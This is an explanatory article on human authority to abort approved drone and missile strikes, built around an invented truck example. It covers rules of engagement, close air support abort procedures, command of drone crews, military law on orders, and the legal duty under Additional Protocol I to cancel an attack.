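# Human authority to abort autonomous drone strikes: rules of engagement, records and responsibility

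## What is the authority to abort, and how does it differ from the authority to strike?

The authority to abort is a person's recognised power to stop an armed attack that someone has already approved. Armed forces need it because the scene on the ground can change between the decision to attack and the impact. Drones and targeting software have made it harder to tell who can still stop an attack, or whether anyone can, because a program may find the target, a commander may approve it, and a missile may steer itself over the last stretch. Much of the public material on this question is American because the United States publishes its weapons policy in some detail, though it keeps parts of its rules on the use of force secret.

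*Engagement authority* is the power to approve an attack on a particular target. *Abort authority* is the power to stop an approved attack, or order it stopped, even after the weapon has left the aircraft. The same person may hold both, but often does not.

An invented case, the truck example, illustrates the difference. Software that analyses a drone's video proposes a truck in a courtyard as a target, and a commander approves an attack on it. The operator, who controls the drone, releases a missile from 8 kilometres away, and it will take 25 seconds to reach the truck. Five seconds after release, with 20 seconds left before impact, two people who may be children walk towards the truck.

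### From detection to impact

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. Software can now do much of this work. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the tasks: acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking those already selected, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in the last stage of its flight. In the truck example, the software does the early tasks on this list and presents a possible target, but no attack takes place until a person agrees.

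The commander with engagement authority approves the candidate as a target. Who holds that authority depends on the operation. For close air support, meaning air attacks near friendly troops, the Marine Corps Training Command teaches that the ground commander at the lowest level is responsible for using the aircraft, unless a higher commander has withheld that authority. Procedures written for close air support have also spread to strikes where no friendly troops are near. *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS*, by Major E. Aaron Brady, describes a case based on a real event in the campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew found a column of vehicles 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly forces, and a controller hundreds of kilometres away ran the attack over satellite radio. Brady considers this a misuse of the procedures, but the case also shows that approval of a target and clearance to release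 weapons are separate permissions, given at different points in the flight. The controller tells the crew that they have approval to strike the convoy, then tells them to expect weapons clearance on the final run.

The operator carries out the attack by keeping the camera on the truck, making sure it is the one the commander meant, and releasing the missile once cleared. The operator is also likely to be the first to see two figures come into view.

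A legal adviser, in American usage a judge advocate, may sit near the commander. According to *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's Operational Law Handbook, judge advocates help write the rules for using force, brief commanders on them and train troops in them, while the commanders remain responsible for the rules. The same division applies to a single strike. The lawyer can tell the commander that the figures in the courtyard change the legal position, but does not control the weapon and, as a rule, does not command the person who does.

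### Rules of engagement, the law of war and safety rules

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that set out when, where, against whom and how force may be used. The official American definition covers the circumstances in which forces will "initiate and/or continue combat engagement" with other forces they meet. The word "continue" means that ROE still apply after the first shot, including to a commander who has already approved the use of force. But the definition concerns fighting between forces, not the flight of one missile, so it does not settle the truck example.

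The US Secretary of Defense approves the standing ROE, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, issues them. When the handbook appeared, the version in force dated from June 2005. Lower-level commanders can add rules for a region or a mission. Some of these rules put legal duties into practice, such as sparing religious property. Others have little to do with law, and political leaders may put certain targets or weapons off limits because they worry about world opinion or fear that the fighting will spread. In a coalition, each state remains bound by its own law and policy, so two drones of different nations could circle the same courtyard under different rules.

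The law of war is the treaty and customary law that binds forces whatever their orders. Rules of engagement (ROE) can be, and often are, stricter than this law, but a commander cannot use them to permit what it forbids. Safety rules are separate from both. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, describes them as guidance on weapon hazards that could cause a serious mishap, such as accidental death or damage. Anyone who authorises or operates weapons covered by the directive must follow all three.

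An operator can have different reasons for stopping the same missile. If the two people are children, the strike may become unlawful, and in some such cases the law requires cancelling the attack. If they are armed men, but the mission's ROE bar any strike once unidentified people enter the courtyard, the operator must stop the strike even if it is lawful. And if the operator notices before release that the missile's guidance is faulty, a safety rule may require a halt though nothing in the courtyard has changed.

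### Permission to fire and the power to stop

Firing at the truck requires permission from a particular person. An operator who releases the missile without it has broken the rules, even if the truck turns out to be full of rockets. Stopping usually requires much less authority. An operator who sees the figures before release can hold fire and report why, and does not ordinarily need the commander to withdraw the approval first.

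It makes sense to give more people the authority to abort a strike than the authority to order one, because an abort can be reversed and a strike cannot. If an operator aborts by mistake, the target may get away, and someone may have to find it and approve the attack again.

American ROE follow a similar pattern. Commanders can modify the standing rules through what the handbook calls supplemental measures. Those reserved to the President, the Secretary of Defense or the regional commanders are generally permissive, meaning that they allow a weapon or tactic that the rules otherwise restrict. Those left to subordinate commanders are all restrictive. A subordinate who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary through the chain of command. These measures concern standing rules rather than single attacks, so they are only an analogy for abort authority.

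The asymmetry weakens when the strike protects someone. Under the American rules, unit commanders have a right and an obligation to defend their units against an attack or an imminent threat of one. They need no special approval from above. If the truck were firing on a friendly platoon, an abort could get soldiers in the platoon killed, and "when in doubt, stop" would be much worse advice. The case for a wide power to stop is strongest for a planned strike on a target that threatens nobody at that moment.

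The word "authority" is also ambiguous. According to a paper by the Joint Staff J7, which runs joint training for the US military, commanders use the term "authorities" all the time although doctrine does not define it, and it can mean power, permission, right or ability. This ambiguity matters much more for stopping a strike than for approving one, because the right to stop it and the ability to do so can sit with different people. In the truck example, the commander has the right to order an abort, but the operator has the controls and must receive the order and act on it within twenty seconds. If the missile cannot receive a command in flight, neither of them can stop it, even if both have the right to.

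### What counts as stopping

A commander who refuses to approve a strike on the proposed truck is using engagement authority, which includes the authority to refuse. The refusal is not an abort because no attack had been approved. Recording such refusals as aborts would overstate how often the authority to abort is used.

An abort before release comes after the approval, while the missile is still on the aircraft. In Brady's convoy case, it would fall between the approval of the target and the end of the final run. It is the easiest abort to carry out because the operator only has to hold fire.

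After release, the strike goes ahead unless somebody sends a command to abort, and the weapon has to be able to receive that command and still have room to turn away. Many weapons cannot do this. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Michael Horowitz sketches a future air-to-air missile that switches on its own seeker after launch, finds an enemy aircraft with image-recognition software and flies into it, with no means for anyone to overrule it on the way. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the 2023 directive, considers the missile acceptable because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator chose to launch. That may be right about who is responsible, but nobody would be able to abort the strike after launch.

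Switching a system off is different from aborting a strike. The Department of Defense requires that trained operators have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the functions of such weapons. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, has an automatic mode that the operator turns on when threats arrive faster than a person can handle them. Turning the mode off stops the gun from firing on its own at any target. In the truck example, shutting down the targeting software would prevent its next proposal but would not stop the missile already in the air. The distinction is less clear for a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches or waits and attacks by flying into its target. The system and the weapon are one object, so a single command might end both the search and the attack.

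### Weapon classes and the loop

How much a person can stop also depends on what the weapon does by itself. The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that an operator has selected, which may be a single vehicle or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not any tank of a given model. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous system designed to let the operator intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

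These classes are a poor guide to which weapons a person can stop, because a more autonomous weapon can be easier to stop than a less autonomous one. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, yet it may be impossible to recall once launched. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems can select and engage targets on their own, but CNAS notes that both can quickly revert to human control. The difference is often a data link. CNAS describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a weapon built to fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. Its tests succeeded, but defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, and it never entered service. A data link to an operator could have reduced that risk, but it would have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

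People who don't draft Pentagon policy more often describe these classes by the human's place in relation to "the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a semi-autonomous weapon as having a human "in the loop", a supervised one as having a human "on the loop" who can monitor and halt it, and a fully autonomous one as having the human out of the loop. According to CNAS, a machine with a person in the loop does its task and waits for the person to act before it continues, while a machine with a person on the loop senses, decides and acts, and the person may intervene.

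A commander who has to approve a strike on a truck can respond to doubt by waiting, because the strike won't happen without approval. A supervisor on the loop can only halt the strike, so it goes ahead if they wait. Distraction, a frozen screen or honest uncertainty about whether the people in view are children therefore has the same effect as consent.

The truck strike changes category at release. It begins as a semi-autonomous attack with people in the loop, because a person chose the truck. After release, the strike goes ahead by default. For the next 25 seconds the operator is on the loop if the missile can take a command, and out of it if not. Horowitz would drop the loop vocabulary because it suggests continuous human oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons do not have. He points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, only "appropriate levels of human judgment"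 over the use of force. His objection to the vocabulary is sound, but the judgment he puts in its place is made before launch, so it cannot take account of what the operator sees five seconds after release.

Michael Carey goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). He argues that human approval of every engagement is "effectively dead" as a main safeguard, because it needs a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and the war in Ukraine has made all three scarce. Where jamming cuts the link, he writes, human involvement often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. He also doubts that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds is exercising judgment. If he is right, a person may not really have selected the truck, even though a commander approved the strike. Carey proposes that commanders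 decide in advance by loading the drone with a map of zones and time limits, each restricting what the drone may do alone. When a time limit expires, the drone falls back to its most restrictive mode. Such a map could keep a drone from attacking on its own in a courtyard that the commander had marked as inhabited. If the commander had marked it as empty, the map would not protect the two people who then walked in, unless the drone could recognise them and break off.

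## Who may stop an approved strike, and can a superior overrule them?

In American close air support, anyone taking part in an attack may call it off before the weapon leaves the aircraft. *Close Air Support* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual that sets out this procedure, covers both drones and crewed aircraft. A newer edition replaced it in 2019, so it is a better guide to how abort calls work than to the exact wording now in force. The manual concerns attacks near friendly troops, but crews also use its procedures when no friendly troops are nearby, as Brady's convoy case showed.

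### Abort calls and their codes

A controller talks to the aircraft on behalf of the ground commander. The commander remains responsible for every weapon fired but delegates authority to clear particular attacks to the controller, who directs each run with a few fixed words. "Continue" means the aircraft may fly on but may not release a weapon. "Cleared hot" permits release on that pass, and "abort" ends the attack. Controllers may say "cleared" only when they want a weapon released, which lowers the risk that a crew on a practice run drops a bomb.

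When a pilot reports the start of the final run, everyone else on the radio keeps quiet, except to call an abort, until the controller has cleared or aborted the attack. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "anyone can and should call an abort at any time they deem necessary". The word "should" means that somebody who sees a problem and stays silent has not followed the procedure. The crew are meant to treat the call as an instruction, since *Multiservice Brevity Codes*, an older glossary of radio words shared by the American services, defines "abort" as a "directive call".

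Rank matters less when someone calls off a strike than it does elsewhere in the armed forces. The controller is often a sergeant and the pilot an officer, but the pilot breaks off when the controller says so. "Anyone" who may call an abort means anyone taking part in the attack, which excludes a company that supplied the targeting software and is not on the radio channel.

The controller has less discretion than the others. The manual requires the controller to order an abort if the aircraft is lined up on the wrong target, if friendly troops appear to be in danger, or if it is necessary for the aircrew's safety. The controller must also watch for civilians entering the area, but the paragraph on aborts does not require an abort if they do. In the truck example, the controller would have to abort if two friendly soldiers walked into the courtyard, but this paragraph would allow the controller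 to decide if two children did, although the law of war might require an abort.

An enemy listening to the radio could also transmit a false "abort", so crews and controllers agree on a code. When the aircraft checks in, the flight leader reads out a challenge, such as the letters B, R and T. The controller looks up the correct reply in a secret document, finds that it is D, and writes it down without transmitting it. To stop the attack, the controller calls "abort delta" three times. An enemy who heard the challenge cannot work out the reply. If nobody has set a code, saying "abort" three times is enough. A controller handling several flights may give them all the same code. Anyone who uses a code on a channel the enemy may be monitoring has to replace it afterwards.

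Abort codes protect a strike against false abort calls but may make it harder to give a genuine one. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, explains that any participant can abort an attack when the call is made "in the clear", meaning uncoded, and that where a code replaces the plain word, every participant must know it. A soldier who joined the radio channel late, or an analyst who was never on it, may not know the code. Neither source makes clear what a crew should do if an unfamiliar voice calls an uncoded "abort". Breaking off seems better for a planned strike, but worse if friendly troops are under fire and the enemy has learned to imitate a controller.

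The Marine Corps' *NATO Close Air Support Formats* suggest how armed forces have balanced these risks. The check-in form for a permissive environment, where the enemy poses little threat to aircraft, has a line for the abort code. The shorter form for an uncertain or hostile environment does not, although false calls seem most likely in a hostile environment. The line was probably left out to keep transmissions short, which gives the enemy less to intercept. Crews can also agree on the code before take-off, and Fighter Sweep notes that their written mission instructions often contain it.

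### Trying again after an abort

An abort ends one attempt but leaves the target on the list, so the aircraft can attack again if the commander still wants the target destroyed. The rules on second attacks in the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual are mainly about targets that survived the first weapon, but the same reasoning also fits a strike that somebody stopped. The controller has to approve the new attack, check that the earlier restrictions still apply and clear the release again. A new target close to the old one does not need a full new briefing, but the controller must make sure that the crew are looking at the right target.

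This protection is weaker under what the manual calls Type 3 control. Types 1 and 2 require clearance for each pass, but under Type 3 the controller says "cleared to engage" and the aircraft may attack repeatedly within set limits until that permission ends. The manual does not specify whether an abort cancels the permission or only the current pass, so a careful controller would withdraw the permission explicitly. If the controller in the truck example stopped a Type 3 attack because of the two figures and said nothing more, the crew might reasonably believe they could return once the figures had left the camera's view.

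### Aborting after release

The rule is stricter once the missile is in the air. The commander must have authorised a post-launch abort before the attack and chosen a point where the missile may land instead. The controller tells the crew where this point is and when to use it, the crew read the instructions back, and the controller adds "post launch abort approved as briefed". A crew whose weapon cannot change course must say so. The manual warns that "silence is not consent", and without approval the crew may not divert the missile at all.

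The strictness makes sense because an operator who steers a missile away from the courtyard is choosing a new place for it to hit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that moving the impact point may increase the danger to civilians or friendly troops, so the new location needs the same kind of approval as the original target. Stopping a strike therefore takes less authority than ordering one only while the weapon is still on the aircraft.

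In the truck example, suppose that before launch the commander approved an empty field to the east as the abort point. The operator can then send the missile there on seeing the two figures. If the commander approved no abort point, the procedure forbids the operator to divert the missile, even with 20 seconds left and an obviously empty field beside the courtyard. The manual allows departures from doctrine in exceptional circumstances but leaves that judgment to the commander. A commander watching the same video could authorise a diversion if the order reached the operator in time.

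The person who fired a missile may not be the one who can still redirect it, because many missiles follow a laser spot and the laser can be on another aircraft. In one of the manual's templates, a helicopter fires a Hellfire missile with a flight time of 14 seconds while a jet holds the laser on the target. An abort order that reached only the helicopter during those 14 seconds would have no effect unless its crew passed it to the jet.

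### Who can speak up in a drone crew

The operator in the truck example does work that several people share on a large American drone. On an MQ-9 Reaper, the pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, while a sensor operator aims the camera and the laser. A mission intelligence coordinator connects both crew members with analysts who may be watching the video from another base.

Each of them may call an abort, but their powers differ. The pilot commands the aircraft and can stop the attack by not releasing the missile. The sensor operator cannot release the missile alone but controls the laser, and so can divert it after launch. The intelligence coordinator has no control over the weapon and has to tell the crew. Analysts elsewhere are in the weakest position. Under the manual they may call an abort, but they are not given a radio, and much of their contact with the crew is through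 typed messages. An analyst who recognises a child has to type a message, which someone in the crew then has to read aloud.

### Air defence orders and naval practice

Air defence crews, who shoot at aircraft and missiles, have their own stop orders. The strongest in American and NATO air defence is "hold fire", an emergency command to stop firing and, "if technically possible", to prevent missiles already in flight from reaching the target. An officer might give it on discovering that the target is a friendly aircraft. "Weapons hold" is instead a standing status under which crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

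| Order or practice | What it requires | Weapons already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Abort, in close air support | End the attack before release | Outside the ordinary call |
| Post-launch abort | Steer the weapon to a point approved earlier | Crews divert them, if they still can |
| Cease engagement | Stop the firing sequence against one target | They continue to the target |
| Cease fire | Stop firing but keep tracking | They continue to the target |
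| Hold fire | Stop firing at once | Crews stop them if technically possible |
| Command by negation | Act unless a superior forbids it | Depends on the weapon |

Two of the three air defence orders thus let a launched missile finish its flight, so the wording of an order matters as much as the speed of the decision. If a supervisor sees that the target is an airliner and says "cease fire" after launch, the crew can obey fully and the missile can still destroy the airliner.

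Under the US Navy's *command by negation*, the officer commanding a group of ships delegates a task such as air defence to a subordinate, who acts without waiting for permission and keeps the superior informed. The superior intervenes only to forbid something. Naval officers often announce a plan with the abbreviation UNODIR, "unless otherwise directed", and carry it out if nobody objects. The practice suits fleets because missiles approach ships quickly and a superior may be out of radio contact.

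Silence counts as consent here, as it does for a supervisor on the loop, but the rule for post-launch aborts is the opposite. With silence as consent, the crew in the truck example would announce that they were about to attack and go ahead unless the commander objected in time.

### What the secret rules may add

Most ROE for particular operations are secret, because an enemy who knew when pilots had to break off could create those conditions. Standing rules and training handbooks still give some indication of what these ROE contain. Subordinate commanders may add only restrictions, so a mission's ROE may well require an abort where the close air support manual merely allows one.

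ROE can also determine who may overrule an abort. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell controllers to ask before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians means that they must "elevate this decision to the next level of command". If the two figures in the courtyard raise the expected harm above what the commander may approve, only someone higher in the chain of command can order the strike to continue.

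Militaries occasionally release parts of their rules. In July 2009, NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan published extracts from a directive by General Stanley McChrystal that restricted air attacks on houses where civilians were likely to be, but preserved his troops' right to defend themselves. The extracts do not show who could reverse an abort under the unpublished parts, and people outside the chain of command cannot safely assume that two missions follow the same rule.

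### When a superior orders the strike to continue

Suppose the missile is still on the drone. The operator calls an abort because of the two figures, and the commander replies that the strike must go ahead.

"Cleared hot" permits a crew to release a weapon but does not order it to. A crew that holds back may have a good reason, such as cloud over the target, and has not disobeyed anyone merely by doing so. Holding back after an explicit order to attack, however, may be disobedience. The right to call an abort does not include a right to block the target permanently, and the commander still has engagement authority. A superior can therefore overrule an abort, normally by hearing the reason for the abort and then ordering a new attempt. Whether the operator must then obey depends on military law.

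Disobeying a lawful order is an offence under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. Article 90 covers wilful disobedience of a superior commissioned officer, and Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets out how military courts apply the code, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and an operator who disobeys it does so at their own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier's conscience or personal philosophy does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

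The operator doesn't make the final decision on lawfulness either. In *United States v. New* (2001), a soldier had refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform, and the highest American military court treated the lawfulness of the order as a question for the judge. An operator who refuses to fire is therefore predicting the decision of a judge who will rule months later, with far more time and usually more information than the operator had.

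An operator can also be convicted for obeying an unlawful order. In an American court-martial, acting under orders is a defense unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, argued that he had followed orders, but the military appeals court upheld his conviction under that test in 1973. The Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* says that service members must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. An operator whose commander ordered them to fire at the two people because they were children would have to refuse.

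A political dispute in 2025 and 2026 drew attention to this duty but did not change it. In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, appeared with other Democratic lawmakers in a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to censure Kelly and review his retirement rank, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked the punishment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can’t Punish Mark Kelly for ‘Illegal Orders’ Video* (2026), the judge relied on the right to free speech. The ruling therefore concerned a retired officer's speech and did not decide which orders serving officers may refuse.

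The arguments on both sides of the appeal assumed a distinction between lawful and unlawful orders. The government justified the punishment by claiming that the video encouraged troops to disobey lawful orders, but two of the three judges seemed unconvinced at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). Former military leaders who supported Kelly called the duty not to follow unlawful orders "a settled principle of military law", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*, though that was their argument and not a court's finding. If anything, the video understated the rule, because service members must refuse clearly illegal orders.

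### When the operator only doubts

Most conflicts over an abort would be harder than that. The commander still wants to strike the truck, not the two people, and the operator is unsure whether they are children, whether the blast would reach them, or whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain.

The presumption of lawfulness favours the commander here. Under the *Law of War Manual*, subordinates need not screen their superiors' orders for questionable points of legality and may presume them lawful unless they know otherwise. A practical reason for this is that the commander may know the truck is carrying rockets to a launch site, which the operator cannot see on the screen, and the lawfulness of the strike may depend on that fact.

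But the commander may have approved the strike before the two people appeared, and the operator may be the only person to have noticed them. An order given without knowledge of them is a poor guide to whether the strike is lawful. So an operator who has doubts should first make sure that the commander knows what is on the screen. "Two people, possibly children, ten metres from the truck" is far more useful than "I'm not comfortable with this". If the commander hears the report and still orders the attack, the operator has a stronger reason to believe that somebody has weighed the harm, but no reason to obey if the answer makes it plain that the strike is illegal.

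The kind of doubt also matters if a court later examines a refusal. A mistake of fact, such as taking two short adults for children, can be a defence in a court-martial, but a mistake about the law generally isn't. An operator who misread a blurred picture is therefore in a better position than one who correctly saw two civilians but wrongly believed that the law forbids every strike that might harm a civilian, even if both refused for equally decent reasons.

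None of this works well after release. With 20 seconds left, the operator does not have time to describe the scene, wait for an answer and discuss it. An operator approved to abort after launch should already know which circumstances call for it, which is one reason the manual requires crews to be told those circumstances before the attack.

### The Rome Statute and German law

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, starts from the opposite presumption. Under Article 33, a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime unless three conditions all hold: the person had a legal obligation to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". The treaty always treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so the excuse applies only to other crimes,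 chiefly war crimes.

For the truck strike, the American test and Article 33 would often lead to the same result. Neither excuses an operator who knew that the order was illegal or should have recognised an obvious crime. But an American court-martial accepts obedience as a defence unless the accused knew or should have known that the order was illegal, while the international court refuses the defence unless the accused meets every condition. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the court could still try an American operator for a crime committed on the territory of a state that is.

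Article 33 does not help an operator who refuses an order. It covers when obedience excuses a crime, and leaves the punishment of disobedience to each country. Germany's Soldiers Act is unusually direct about refusal. A soldier must not follow an order if doing so would be a crime, and refusing an order that violates human dignity does not count as disobedience. A soldier who refuses an order in the mistaken belief that it violates human dignity escapes responsibility only if the mistake was unavoidable and, in the circumstances the soldier knew of, it was unreasonable to expect a formal challenge instead.

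### If the abort was a mistake

Suppose the operator aborted before release, nobody ordered the strike to continue, the truck drove away, and the two figures turned out to be armed fighters. Misidentifying them is not by itself a crime, and the operator has a strong position because the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that everyone involved should call an abort when they thought it necessary, and the abort defied no order.

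However, the Uniform Code contains no immunity for aborts made in good faith. Dereliction of duty, also an offense under Article 92, includes negligent failures, which a court judges by the care a reasonably prudent person would have taken. An operator who called an abort without looking at the screen could be guilty of it. Commanders can also reprimand operators, give them poor evaluations or remove them from flying duty without a trial, and these measures require much less proof than a conviction does.

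The legal risk is greater if the truck is firing on a friendly platoon that needs the strike. Article 99 of the code punishes people who, before the enemy, wilfully fail to do their utmost to destroy enemy forces, or do not give all practicable help to friendly troops in battle. The maximum penalty is death. A drone operator on another continent may still be covered, because the *Manual for Courts-Martial* treats "before the enemy" as a question of tactical relation, not distance. Prosecutors would have to prove more than a bad decision, and an operator who honestly believed that the missile would kill children could argue that the failure was not wilful.

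In doctrine, a controller announces "troops in contact" when friendly forces, such as the platoon, are under effective fire. The call signals urgency, but crews and controllers remain responsible for avoiding civilian and friendly casualties, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the weapon will land close enough to have at least a one in a thousand chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier, the commander must accept the risk by passing personal initials to the aircraft. The initials cover only the danger from the bomb, not the danger to the same soldiers if the crew decides not to drop it.

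The law thus protects an operator somewhat better for obeying a doubtful order than for refusing one. An operator who fires can plead obedience if the order was not plainly illegal, while one who refuses has to show that the order was unlawful or that they made an excusable mistake of fact. This gives a frightened or junior operator a reason to fire. The rule that anyone should call an abort counters that pressure, but mainly before a superior has heard the objection and repeated the order.

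Diverting a missile without approval may carry the greatest legal risk. Mistakenly holding fire leaves the target as it was, but an operator who steers a missile into a field that looks empty and kills a farmer has broken an explicit rule and caused a death at a place no commander approved.

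## When must an approved strike be stopped?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main legal duty to stop an attack. It provides that "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. The duty applies even if the commander had good reason to approve the strike, because circumstances can change after approval and the information behind it can turn out to be wrong. ROE add further reasons to stop, some of them unrelated to the law.

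### What has to become apparent

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test almost anywhere, but a truck usually meets it only because of how someone is using it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while it is doing so. If fighters unload their rockets from the truck in the courtyard and return it to the farmer who owns it, the truck is civilian again, although it looks the same from above.

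Hospitals, medical vehicles and certain other objects have special protection. An operator who sees a red crescent on a truck's roof would normally have to stop the strike. A medical vehicle can lose its protection if the enemy uses it for harmful acts, but generally only after a warning.

The third ground requires comparing the civilian harm the attacker expects with the strike's "concrete and direct military advantage". The harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as a village losing its water if the blast destroys a pump beside the truck. A strike can also become unlawful because the advantage shrinks. If the fighters have already fired their rockets and abandoned the truck, destroying it achieves much less, and an expected civilian death that was acceptable a minute earlier may now be excessive.

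The operator can often see the likely civilian harm but not the military advantage it must be weighed against. Several states measure the advantage expected from an attack as a whole rather than from each strike, and the ICRC accepts this where the strikes belong to one concerted attack with defined limits. If ten missiles are hitting a rocket battery at once and the truck is part of that battery, the commander may count the advantage of disabling the whole battery, which the operator's screen does not show.

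"Apparent" sets a high threshold, and on its own it might let an operator continue despite serious doubt. A neighbouring rule, Article 57(2)(a)(i), addresses doubt by requiring whoever plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that this duty concerns the particular truck about to be hit, not trucks of that kind, and that it lasts until the engagement begins. So before release, anyone responsible for the decision who starts to doubt the target must check again if they can, even if nothing yet shows that the truck is civilian.

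States disagree about how much doubt should prevent an attack. Sari reports that the British manual refers to "substantial doubt", Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out attacks based on "mere speculation". The Red Cross commentary of 1987 called for more information even in cases of slight doubt. Many lawyers reject that standard because wartime intelligence is rarely complete. Sari considers a fixed threshold misguided because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. On that view, a commander should be surer before striking a parked truck that will still be there in ten minutes than before striking one that is preparing to fire.

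### Who has to stop the attack

The verification rule applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the rule on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must do so. According to Sari, the drafters gave people who launch attacks separate obligations from planners because earlier observations might be partly wrong and circumstances might have changed. This suggests that the duty to cancel applies to the operator, who is often the first to see the change.

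Even the rule for planners can apply to low-ranking soldiers. Switzerland and Austria argued during the negotiations that only senior commanders could realistically carry out these duties, but Switzerland withdrew its reservation in 2005. The British manual now extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a similar view from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law of cyber operations that he helped to write. The manual's experts concluded that people who neither planned nor approved an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that the target is protected.

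The duty therefore binds both the commander and the operator, although what each must do depends on what they know and control. An operator who recognises an ambulance can stop the attack without asking anyone. An operator who sees two civilians but doesn't know why the truck matters cannot judge whether the strike is proportionate, and has to report them to someone who can. A commander who receives that report must reconsider the strike, even if it was lawful to approve it an hour earlier.

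### Feasibility and the American position

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it is bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC holds that the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities parallel the Protocol's and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. Rule 19 of its 2005 study of customary law requires each party to a conflict to "do everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack once the target proves not to be military or the expected civilian harm proves excessive. Rule 19 does not cover special protection, but other customary rules protect hospitals and medical transport.

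*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) also treats most of the Protocol's rules on attacks as customary. In the US *Law of War Manual*, the duty is part of a wider obligation to take feasible precautions, which may include cancelling or suspending an attack because of new information. In practice this differs little from the treaty's stronger-sounding "shall be cancelled", because the manual also forbids attacks on civilian objects and attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. An American commander who learns before release that a strike would break either prohibition must stop it.

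Rule 19 uses the word "feasible", which means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Article 57(2)(b) does not use the word, but the Protocol cannot sensibly be read as requiring the impossible. Jensen gives a missile and a shell from a field gun as examples of weapons that nobody may be able to stop after firing, and he describes the duty as continuing until launch. The ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting information during the attack, as far as they can. For a missile that can still receive commands, the ICRC's reading fits the treaty better, because the treaty applies to the attack, which continues while the missile is in the air.

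Military considerations can limit what is feasible. Flying lower for a better view might expose the drone to enemy fire, and the only other drone in the area might be needed to protect troops. But inconvenience alone does not make a check infeasible. If the operator can hold fire and keep the drone circling for two minutes without any real disadvantage, the commander cannot claim that checking the target was impracticable.

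### Reasons that come from ROE

Because of secrecy, outsiders can describe the usual ROE reasons for an abort, but not the exact limits in a given operation. A common reason is the loss of *positive identification*, the certainty about a target's identity that the ROE require. NATO doctrine defines it as reasonable certainty that a specific person or object is a valid military objective. Crews normally maintain it by tracking the target until they attack. If the truck passes under a bridge where three similar trucks are parked, the crew may no longer know which one the commander approved. ROE that require continuous identification would then require an abort. The law would require the crew to verify the target again, and might permit the attack if they quickly found the right truck.

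Sari treats positive identification as a policy that helps forces obey the law, not as a legal threshold. A strike can meet this requirement and still be unlawful. For example, a crew may be certain that a truck is the one on the target list but not know that its owner got it back that morning.

A strike must also stop if the expected civilian harm exceeds the level that the commander may approve, even if that harm would not be legally excessive. Someone more senior can accept the harm and let the strike continue, but nobody in the chain of command can approve a strike that the law forbids.

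The controller's duty to abort a strike that endangers friendly troops comes from military procedure, because Article 57 protects civilians and does not regulate the danger an attack poses to the attacker's own soldiers. Mission ROE may add a minimum distance.

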